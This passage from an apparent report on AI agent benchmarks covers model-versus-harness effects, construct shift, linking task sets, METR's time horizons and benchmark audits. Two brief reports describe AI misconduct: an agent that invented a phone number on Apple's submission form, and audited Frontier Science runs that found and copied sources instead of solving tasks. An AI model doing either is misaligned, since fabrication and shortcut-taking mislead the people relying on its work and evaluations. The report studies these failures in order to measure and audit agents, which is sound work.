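New models usually come with new harnesses, so it's hard to tell from agent benchmarks which of the two produced a gain. In METR's data for the hardest tasks, if we compare only models run on a harness used in both periods, just one newer model remains, and it isn't a reasoning model. The extra progress on those tasks could therefore come from better models, better harnesses or both. Meng and colleagues found a smaller effect on hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 2.3 percentage points a year, but it wasn't statistically significant, and better harnesses could again explain some or all of it.

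Suppose an old model passes 40% of tasks in its old harness and a new model passes 70% in a new one. The gain is 1.25 logits, but these two results can't show how much of it comes from the model and how much from the harness. If the old model passes 55% in the new harness, the harness accounts for about 0.61 logits and the model for about 0.65.

Ge and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole leaderboards. They replace an agent's single ability with the sum of two:

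log-odds of passing = θ(model) + θ(harness) − b(task)

This method works when the same models appear in several harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, it predicted results for new combinations of known models and harnesses with an accuracy of 0.930, where 0.5 is guessing. Predictions using only each task's average pass rate had an accuracy of 0.852. On Terminal-Bench, the method's estimates of model ability correlated at 0.974 with estimates from runs in a single fixed harness.

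Good predictions don't guarantee that ability is divided correctly between model and harness, however. Of the 72 harnesses in the combined data, 46 appear only once. The estimate for such a harness includes anything unusual about that one agent, such as how well its model and harness suit each other. Ge and colleagues also tried other formulas on SWE-bench Verified. Adding the two abilities scored 0.939, while using only the higher or only the lower scored 0.937, so the data provide little evidence for addition over the alternatives.

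If model and harness effects add, changing the harness has the same effect, in logits, on every model. The harness experiments by Fan and colleagues contradict this. Leaving agents with only a command line lowered Mistral-Medium-3.5's overall score by 0.97 logits but raised the 550B Nemotron model's by 0.16. Ge and colleagues warn that their additive assumption may fail more often as developers train models together with specialised harnesses.

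This method therefore partly solves the problem, for models and harnesses that overlap and don't depend heavily on each other. A better solution is to run at least one old and one new model in both the old and the new harness. The results show whether the new harness helps both models equally. Evaluators should do this while the old model is still available, because developers have already withdrawn many of the leading models from before September 2024.

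### Why a good fit doesn't rule out a shift

A single ability can describe every score perfectly while the bottleneck skill changes. Suppose that all tasks on a benchmark are equally hard and that each requires both locating a fault and repairing it, so the score is the product of the two success rates. With each new model, locating improves by two logits and repairing by half a logit:

| Model | Locating | Repairing | Score | Rasch ability | Bottleneck |
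|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 62% | 17% | −1.60 | Locating |
| B | 73% | 73% | 53% | 0.14 | Neither |
| C | 95% | 82% | 78% | 1.26 | Repairing |

Each model has the same chance of success on every task, so the Rasch model fits these results exactly, with a difficulty of zero for every task, and there is no differential item functioning. Yet the score mainly reflects locating for model A and repairing for model C.

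The same thing can happen when two skills improve equally, as in the earlier example where easy tasks depend on reading error messages and harder ones depend on planning. Those results fit the Rasch model exactly, so a test for extra gains on hard tasks would not detect any, even though the bottleneck moved to planning. Conversely, a positive δ doesn't prove that a different skill has become important, because hard programming problems may require more of the same kind of reasoning as easy ones.

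*CurveShift* therefore tests whether newer models depart from a pattern set by task difficulty, not whether the score reflects a different skill. To test whether the skill has changed, evaluators need tasks with different demands and models that are better at some skills than others.

Suppose they add tasks that name the faulty file, so that only repairing matters. Models A, B and C pass 62%, 73% and 82% of these. The models keep the same order on both kinds of task, so one ability can still describe all the results if each kind has its own curve. Now suppose model D locates 58% of faults and repairs 92% of those it locates. It ties with B at 53% on the original tasks but passes 92% of the new ones, compared with B's 73%, so no single ability can explain both results.

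Developers with different priorities sometimes produce models with uneven skills, as the Claudiness component suggests. Evaluators could also create them by training copies of one model on a single skill, such as searching code. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers can alter AI models in ways that they can't alter people. With enough uneven models, evaluators could use demand profiles to group the tasks and estimate δ separately for those that require a lot of searching, repairing or planning.

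### Looking for separate skills in the scores

Two skills can be separate even when they are almost perfectly correlated. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 language models to 14,042 questions. They estimated one ability for science, technology and mathematics and another for all other subjects. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, but a statistical model with both still predicted unseen answers better than a model with one. The analysis used about 14 million answers, far more than any agent benchmark provides.

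Kearns looked for skills in the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks, without deciding in advance which tasks belonged together. In the ordinary factor analysis mentioned earlier, the dominant factor, which Kearns interprets as a proxy for model size, accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns then converted the scores to a logistic scale, allowed for guessing and included model size as an influence on ability. This produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

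The change of scale, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Converting the scores without including size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). Size clearly matters too, since removing its estimated effect lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

The three factors begin to rise at different model sizes. The first to rise is strongest on counting and simple parsing, the second involves reasoning and understanding meaning, such as recognising sarcasm, and the third involves keeping track of several steps. We would expect this pattern if an average score reflected different skills in small and large models. But the tasks were multiple-choice questions, and Kearns inferred what each factor means from the tasks it was strongest on, so the result is only suggestive for agents.

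### How much data these tests need

A leaderboard can provide much less evidence than its number of models suggests. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models include only 869 distinct ones, which come from 50 combinations of model family and size. The 66 entries in *CurveShift* represent 57 underlying models from 11 developers. When Meng and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same developer, the interval for their raw estimate widened to between −0.25 and +0.73. Sühr and colleagues point out that there is no agreed population of language models from which to draw a representative sample.

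Tests on single tasks are rarely practical. Suppose ten old and ten new models have the same overall ability and pass a particular task about half the time. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups on that task extends about 1.75 logits in each direction. Detecting a difference of 0.40 logits would take around 200 independent models in each group. Testing many tasks separately also produces false positives. At the usual 5% level, about five of every 100 unchanged tasks will appear to have changed by chance. Evaluators should therefore test groups of tasks, chosen before they look at the results.

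Each model added to the analysis also adds an unknown ability. If the analysis estimates every ability and every difficulty together, errors in the difficulties can remain however many models it includes. Statisticians call this the incidental parameters problem. Paquin and Jain avoid it by averaging over the likely distribution of abilities instead of treating each ability as a separate fixed number.

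No amount of data can reveal a change that affects every task equally. If newer models had memorised all of a benchmark's answers to the same extent, their memorisation would appear as higher ability in the Rasch model. Tests for differential item functioning compare tasks with one another, so they need a reference group of tasks that the evaluator has reason to believe hasn't changed. The LiveCodeBench result has the same ambiguity, because newer models could be unusually good at the hard problems or unusually poor at the easy and medium ones.

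An estimate near zero may also mean that the data can't answer the question. Meng and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis on five mathematics contests from 2025, but each contest's results included at most two models from before September 2024. The calculation still returned an effect of about +0.001.

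## Joining successive task sets into one trend

Few models from before September 2024 were tested on the 2025 mathematics contests. A similar gap arises whenever evaluators replace or extend a benchmark, leaving older models with scores on the old tasks and newer models with scores on the new ones. Drawing one trend through both sets of scores requires linking them, which means placing them on one scale. If the two task sets reflect different abilities, the apparent improvement depends on how the scores are linked.

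### Linking through shared tasks

*Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, by Briggs, explains that schools have this problem whenever they build a vertical scale, because tests for different grades differ in content and difficulty. In the most common design, pupils in two grades answer some of the same items. Their results on these shared items show how far apart the two groups are, and testers use that distance to place all the other items on the scale.

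The same method works for agents. Suppose evaluators replace a coding benchmark but keep 200 of its tasks in the new one. Half of the shared tasks are short repairs, and half are long changes that require planning. Model A took only the old benchmark before its developer withdrew it, and model B took only the new one. The Rasch model gives B's gain over A as the difference between their log-odds of passing the shared tasks:

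| Shared tasks used for the link | A passes | B passes | B's gain in logits | B's chance on an old task that A passes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short repairs | 70% | 90% | 1.35 | 79% |
| 100 long changes | 10% | 60% | 2.60 | 93% |
| Average of the two links | | | 1.98 | 88% |

All three calculations are correct, and they differ because B has improved more at long changes than at short repairs. An evaluator who kept only the short tasks, perhaps because they are cheaper to run, would report about half as much progress as one who kept only the long tasks. With 100 tasks of each kind, chance is unlikely to explain this difference, though it plausibly could with 20 of each.

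*Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* (Student, Briggs and Davis, 2025) found this pattern in real data from i-Ready Diagnostic, a commercial mathematics test, for grades 3 to 7. Linking neighbouring grades through items from the upper grade made average growth look much larger than linking them through items from the lower grade, and a mixture gave results in between. The upper-grade items also appeared more likely to have comparability problems across grades. One possible reason is that younger pupils haven't yet studied some of the material, so part of the measured growth comes from meeting a topic for the first time. Similarly, an old agent may fail every long task because its context fills up, and a newer agent with a larger context will then appear to have improved enormously at whatever those tasks were supposed to measure.

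Like the choice of items, the scaling method affects the measured trend. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* (2009) used the same Colorado reading results to build eight vertical scales, which differed in their item response model, linking method and ability estimator. Growth slowed in the higher grades on all eight scales, but the apparent pattern of growth depended on how much these choices stretched or compressed the scale. The direction of a trend can therefore be much more certain than its size.

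Errors in the size of growth matter when people use growth to assign credit. An AI developer could lose credit to a later developer, just as teachers can lose credit to later teachers in Martineau's analysis. If a developer improves its model's planning while the benchmark still mostly tests fault-finding, its progress barely shows in the score. When evaluators later add tasks that require planning, the next developer's model may appear to have made the whole advance.

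### What testers do when the construct changes

One remedy is to give up the common scale. *A Comparison of Different Methods That Deal With Construct Shift* used simulated data to compare three ways of ranking teachers: putting all grades on one scale and ignoring the shift, using a scale with a general dimension and grade-specific ones, and using each grade's scores separately. Separate scores gave the best rankings in most conditions. The scale with several dimensions did slightly better only for the last year's teachers when the shift was large. Unlike a teacher ranking, a trend line requires a measure of total progress since the start, so for agent benchmarks this remedy means publishing separate trends.

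Another remedy is to track several dimensions separately. *An Application of Multidimensional Vertical Scaling* (Weeks, 2018) applies this approach to tests whose construct changes across grades. An agent benchmark could have one trend line for locating faults and another for planning, each linked across task sets by shared tasks that depend on that skill. This requires enough shared tasks for every skill and enough models that are better at some skills than others.

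The projection method that Strachan and colleagues studied would keep a single trend line for one chosen ability. If evaluators choose fault-finding, better planning raises a model's score only to the extent that planning predicts fault-finding. The line then measures the same ability throughout, but it can miss most recent progress if that progress was in planning.

### How METR builds the time horizon

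METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure agents of very different strength on one scale. It links task sets through the time a skilled person takes to complete each task, rather than through shared tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50% time horizon is the human task length at which an agent would be expected to succeed half the time, not how long the agent works.

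Version 1.1 of the suite has 228 tasks from three sources:

| Source | Tasks | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | Single short actions in software work, some of which take a person only seconds |
| HCAST | 157 | Software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, from minutes to many hours |
| RE-Bench | 5 | Long AI research tasks, mostly about optimising a program or a model |

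METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks under timed conditions, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. If nobody attempted the task or nobody succeeded, an expert or researcher estimates the length. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

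log-odds of passing = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the agent passes about 70% of half-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), is then 12 minutes.

### The case for human time as the link

METR places a task on its scale by timing people on it, so it can add a new task without connecting it to an old one, even if no earlier model attempted it. Ordinary benchmarks can't be extended this way, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, points out that they don't allow meaningful comparison between models as different as GPT-2 and o1. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* how Epoch's index makes such comparisons possible by linking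 benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. But the index's units have no meaning outside it, so employers and governments can't interpret them as they can hours of skilled work. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that a trend in task length can be extended to any date, whereas nobody can forecast scores for the AI systems of 2035 on benchmarks that don't exist yet.

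The time horizon is also less vulnerable to construct shift than a skill score would be, because it is a claim about whether an agent can finish tasks of a given length. That claim can remain true even if the skill that limits the agent changes as tasks get longer. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can finish a two-hour programming job may not care whether debugging or planning limits it.

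The trend has also held up well. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less secure, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

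The doubling time is more robust than the horizons to errors in the human times. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out. These people would finish sooner than average professionals, so the hard tasks would look too short and the trend would understate progress.

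Human time can link the old and new task sets only if an extra hour of human work makes a task harder for agents in roughly the same way in both. The evidence on this is mixed so far.

### Whether short and long tasks demand the same skills

The shortest tasks in the suite take a single action. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Long tasks therefore require planning, recovering from errors and keeping track of earlier work, none of which a task of a few seconds can test.

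Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well human time tracks difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, using results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. The new curves predicted held-out results better than the best METR formula on all 12 of their measures. Human time predicted difficulty well across the whole suite, but the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

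Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of each model's ability without converting them to hours. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's chart, and were closer to it than their corrected time horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on this suite, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

Length also leaves out much of what makes a particular task hard. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, GPT-5 would have a roughly even chance on each task. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the data. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while the standard formula predicts about 60%. This doesn't prove that tasks of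 equal length require different skills, since they could simply differ in difficulty along a single dimension, but skill differences could explain much of the variation.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Almost all of the difference comes from the five RE-Bench tasks, all of which are public. On one, fixing a damaged text embedding, Opus 4.5 succeeded in half of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in all of its own. On another, the success rate rose from zero to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimisation problems. Strength in optimisation, shown on a handful of tasks, could therefore have added almost five hours to a number that readers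 interpret as general progress on long tasks.

Weakness in one subject could have the opposite effect. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that low accuracy on two-to-four-hour tasks might come from Anthropic's reluctance to train its models on cybersecurity. In a suite this small, the effects of a task's subject and its length may therefore be hard to separate.

Results on short tasks also affect the estimated horizon through the fitted logistic curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower, which moves its 50% point toward longer tasks. When METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and left the results on longer tasks unchanged, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

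#### Untidy work and other subjects

METR acknowledges the measure's limits. Its tasks are self-contained and specify what counts as success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no script can score. In the original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their output as a whole instead of using automatic checks. The people whose times were measured also lacked background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour horizon refers to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

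METR found similar exponential trends in other subjects, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian report that on video-understanding tasks, METR found little correlation between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it, and questioned whether the metric was sound there. The time-horizon calculation can therefore be nearly meaningless for a model in one subject even if it works in others.

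### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

METR revised its task suite in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the changes in enough detail to show how joining two task sets can change a trend. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks because they were confusing, easy to game or wrongly scored, and it added 73. Of the 155 tasks it kept, it changed the definition of 40 and only the human time of another 13, leaving 102 unchanged. It also switched to different software for running the agents.

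METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a substantially different harness, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The table shows six of the models, with horizons in minutes:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
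| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Between the same two models, GPT-4 (1106) and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 34-fold in version 1.0 and 89-fold in version 1.1. The later GPT-4's lead over the earlier one also almost disappeared in version 1.1. Both GPT-4 horizons are in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts little, so they probably depend heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

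The new software explains only a small part of the changes. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software, and each model's horizon was nearly the same on both. It attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals. This is only limited reassurance, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas METR points out that the two suites overlap considerably.

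For models since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. If growth continued for two years, the horizon would increase 21-fold at the first rate and 48-fold at the second.

The longer trend appears unaffected, with a doubling time of 196 days in both versions. But METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its new line joins their old estimates to new ones for GPT-4 and later models. The estimate for the first GPT-4 fell by 35%. If the GPT-3.5 estimate would have fallen by the same proportion on the new tasks, the joined line understates growth between the two models by 0.63 of a doubling, which is about four months of progress at the long-run rate. Slower apparent growth before GPT-4 would then offset faster growth after it. METR marks the three older points on its chart as version 1.0 estimates and notes that the joined trend is slightly less straight.

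### The ceiling in 2026

The larger suite was soon nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Estimating a time horizon requires some tasks that the agent usually passes and some that it usually fails, and the suite had few that Opus 4.6 usually failed. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least once, and the 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

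When models score near a task set's ceiling, small choices in the analysis can change their estimated horizons substantially. In March, METR corrected an error that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so it also reduced the apparent growth in horizons. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to another 35%.

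The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest recorded times are also likely to be too high, because tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to end up among the longest. If the tasks that determine Opus 4.5's horizon really take half as long as METR recorded, and the times for those that determine GPT-4's horizon are correct, there would be 5.5 doublings between GPT-4 (1106) and Opus 4.5 instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be 18% longer.

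METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, falls between version 1.1's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

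These results extend the range of the measure well past the old 16-hour limit. Whether a week-long horizon belongs on the same trend line as a four-minute one depends on how human time relates to AI difficulty among the new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason to expect the roughly straight relation found so far to hold for longer tasks. The curve could have another flat stretch, where horizons would rise sharply with little gain in ability, or a steep one, where real gains in ability would barely raise them.

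Open-ended tasks are harder still to place on the trend line. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judge the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, although METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. A judge's rating of an evaluation design isn't equivalent to passing an automatic test on a coding task, even if both tasks would take a person the same amount of time.

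### Rules for joining task sets

1. Keep a block of old tasks in the new set, with the same text, grader and harness. Choose them before seeing the new models' results, and include short and long tasks for each skill in the claim. Tasks that every model passes or every model fails can't measure the distance between models, so most of the block should be tasks that both old and new models sometimes pass.

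2. Rerun several old models on the whole new set, including weak ones. A single model can't show whether the new set is harder in general or only harder for models like it. In METR's revision, one GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5 rose by 55%, so no single conversion factor could have translated old horizons into new ones. For a measure based on human time, also have people from the same pool attempt both old and new tasks, so that a change in the people doesn't look like a change in the agents.

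3. Calculate the link in more than one way and publish the range. In the example of models A and B, the report should give a gain of 1.35 to 2.60 logits, not just the average of 1.98. Recalculate the link without each task family in turn, and for time horizons, plot estimated AI difficulty against human time to check for flat or steep stretches. State which points on the chart come from the old set.

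4. Leave a gap in the line if the links disagree by more than chance and the disagreement would change the forecast or decision. Do the same if the two sets share too few tasks and models to test a link, as with the move to the much longer workflows of OSWorld 2.0, or if the new tasks use a different standard of success. Plot the new set as a separate line with its own claim, and calculate growth rates only within each line.

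## Keeping a record and deciding when to relabel, repair or retire

Linking two task sets requires old tasks, graders and runs that evaluators may not have kept. Outsiders often lack the information to check a benchmark. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others. A short record published with each score would make many of these checks possible without new runs.

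### What to publish with each score

The record should contain:

- the versions of the tasks, grader and harness, and the limits on steps and spending
- the previous best model's score in the current harness
- the stage pass rates
- the number of passes and failures that reviewers audited, and how many had problems
- the demands of the solved and unsolved tasks, from their demand profiles
- one line stating what the score now mainly reflects

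For each audited run, Shao and colleagues keep the task specification, the trajectory, the submitted work, the grader's output and a content hash for each submitted file, a short code that reveals any later edit. One field in their audit records the ability the task was meant to measure and what the credited result measured. In the flagged Frontier Science runs that people reviewed, 88% of these entries described the same change, from working out an answer to finding and copying the source. A change that recurs that often belongs in the one-line statement.

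Here is a sample record for an invented benchmark of 200 bug-fixing tasks:

| | Model at 20% | Model at 60% | Model at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task version and harness version | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.1 |
| Previous best model in this harness | None | 20% | 62% |
| Pass rate, finding the file | 40% | 90% | 98% |
| Pass rate, writing the repair | 58% | 71% | 89% |
| Pass rate, checking the repair | 87% | 94% | 98% |
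| Audited failures caused by flawed tasks | 5 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 16 of 30 |
| Audited passes that look suspicious | 0 of 40 | 1 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| High search demand, solved and unsolved tasks | 10% and 60% | 47% and 55% | 50% and 50% |
| High reasoning demand, solved and unsolved tasks | 40% and 53% | 35% and 73% | 49% and 57% |
| What the score mainly reflects | Finding the faulty file | Writing a working repair | Meeting requirements that the descriptions omit |

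Between 20% and 60%, the weakest stage changes from finding the file to writing the repair, and the demands of the unsolved tasks shift the same way. At 85%, writing still has the lowest pass rate, but 16 of the 22 failures at that stage come from tests that reject correct repairs. Without those 16 runs, the three pass rates are 98%, 97% and 98%, so no stage stands out and the last line of the record has to change.

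### When to audit again

Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit after any change to the tasks, agents, harness or scoring. New models now arrive so often that a full audit for each one would be too expensive. A cheaper routine is to check a few runs from each new best model and to do a full audit when any of these things happens:

1. The tasks, grader, harness, tools or limits change.
2. A model passes several tasks that every earlier model failed.
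3. The best score has risen 15 points since the last audit.
4. Flawed tasks could account for a third of the failures.
5. A different stage becomes the weakest, or a different demand best separates solved from unsolved tasks.
6. The score and an outside check, such as a private set of tasks, move apart.

The 15 points and the one third are judgements, and no study supports these exact values. How many tasks count as "several" and how far apart two measures have to move are also judgements. Chance sets a rough lower limit on the 15 points. On 200 tasks, two equally good models that score around 60% can differ by almost 10 points through luck, so a 5-point trigger would often lead to unnecessary audits.

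The one-third rule uses the earlier formula, in which flawed tasks make up f/(1 − s) of the failures. They reach a third when the score s is 1 − 3f. SWE-bench Verified has at least 82 flawed tasks out of 500, so evaluators following this rule would have audited it at a score of 51%. OpenAI published its audit when the best score was 80.9%. Evaluators need an estimate of f to apply the rule, so they have to audit a random sample of tasks before release.

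Tasks that passed an earlier audit are also worth auditing again. OpenAI points out that flaws in evaluations are easier to detect now than they were a short time ago.

### Fixed reference systems

An outside check can reveal a change in a benchmark only if the check stays the same, and human graders may become stricter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can prefer either one, call a tie or say that both are bad. The study used 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

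The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. It rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher over time, and voters who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Controlling for the type and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the result. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

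Across the whole site, these rising standards hid most of the progress. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether fixed models could serve as a reference. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes using only pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. Before the subtraction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise in these votes across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Afterwards, the average was 0.19 points, and only three models still had a significant rise.

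The method also works for agent benchmarks graded by people or AI judges. Evaluators can save a set of submissions and have the graders assess them again in every round. Suppose graders accept 70% of the saved submissions in January and 60% in December, while their acceptance of the newest agents' work rises from 40% to 45%. If the graders became stricter by the same amount on both sets, the newest agents gained about 15 points by January's standard. Saved submissions are a more constant reference than Arena's fixed models, which still received new prompts. Evaluators can also rerun a fixed agent, preferably one whose weights they hold so that no developer can withdraw it. A drop in its score beyond chance variation would show that a website or software package had changed.

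The method helps much less with benchmarks graded by fixed tests, because the same repair always gets the same verdict. It also can't correct a construct shift, because the shift depends on how capable an agent is, whereas rising standards affected all the models on Arena similarly. An agent that scores 20% because it can't find the right files will still score 20% for that reason three years later, even if the newest agents' scores now depend on writing repairs. A stable reference score therefore suggests that the test hasn't changed, but the skill that limits stronger agents may have. Rankings don't solve this either, since the gap between two weak agents can reflect a different skill from the gap between two strong ones.

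Chen and colleagues advise against removing all drift, because users' needs may really have risen. They suggest reporting one measure against a fixed standard and another against the current standard.

### Choosing what to do after a shift

The right response depends on what the audit finds:

| Finding | Response | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are sound, but a different skill limits the score | Keep the benchmark under a narrower label | The scores stay comparable, but the claim changes |
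| The grader makes errors | Repair it and regrade the saved runs | The trend continues if runs from every generation survive |
| Task descriptions mislead or leave things out | Repair them and rerun old models | The trend breaks where old models are unavailable |
| Few sound tasks remain unsolved | Replace the benchmark | The new scores need a separate line or a tested link |
| The claim is about long, open-ended work | Add open-world evaluation | There is no trend to continue |

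Narrowing the label is the easiest response. The invented benchmark could be labelled "writing repairs for reported bugs" at 60%, but people will probably keep reading the score as software engineering ability unless the leaderboard prints the new label next to it.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that repairing a benchmark makes it less useful for comparing models over time, which is its purpose. Many faults appear only when a more capable model finds a shortcut or an unusual case, and fixing them means changing the benchmark and rerunning earlier models. This argument is strong when the task descriptions have to change, because an old agent might have acted differently with the new text. It is much weaker when only the grader changes, since evaluators can regrade saved submissions without rerunning the old agents.

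An old benchmark can still be useful after it is replaced. Kapoor and colleagues point out that saturated benchmarks can still measure efficiency and reliability. Two agents that both score 85% may differ tenfold in cost, and they may also differ in consistency. If each task is run five times, an agent with an independent 85% chance of passing each run will pass all five on only 44% of tasks on average, while an agent that always passes the same 85% of tasks will do so on 85%. Telling these agents apart requires more than one run per task.

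#### Open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for testing agents on a few long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, and studying the logs closely. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. In their first experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

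The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed help five times, but only once because of its own limitations, when it lost track of some login details. It also invented a phone number for Apple's form, which was discovered from the logs. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing. The run cost about $1,000. Development cost $25, and most of the rest went to checking on Apple's review.

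A benchmark that recorded only whether Apple approved the app would have missed all of these problems. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge serious weaknesses in their method. Other researchers can't easily reproduce the runs, and chance differences between runs can be larger than differences between agents, so the method can't rank models. One success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Experts have to judge the work and may miss things in very long logs, and human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved alone. Information online also accumulates, so results on the same task a year later aren't comparable. Open-world evaluation can therefore suggest which skill to test next, such as keeping track of information over several days, but it can't show how fast that skill is improving.

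### Checking scores against real work

It takes less work to keep the benchmark's tasks and check whether people would use the results. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, which a maintainer accepts by merging it. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

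The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. To account for how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 points below their test scores. METR concludes that maintainers wouldn't merge roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests.

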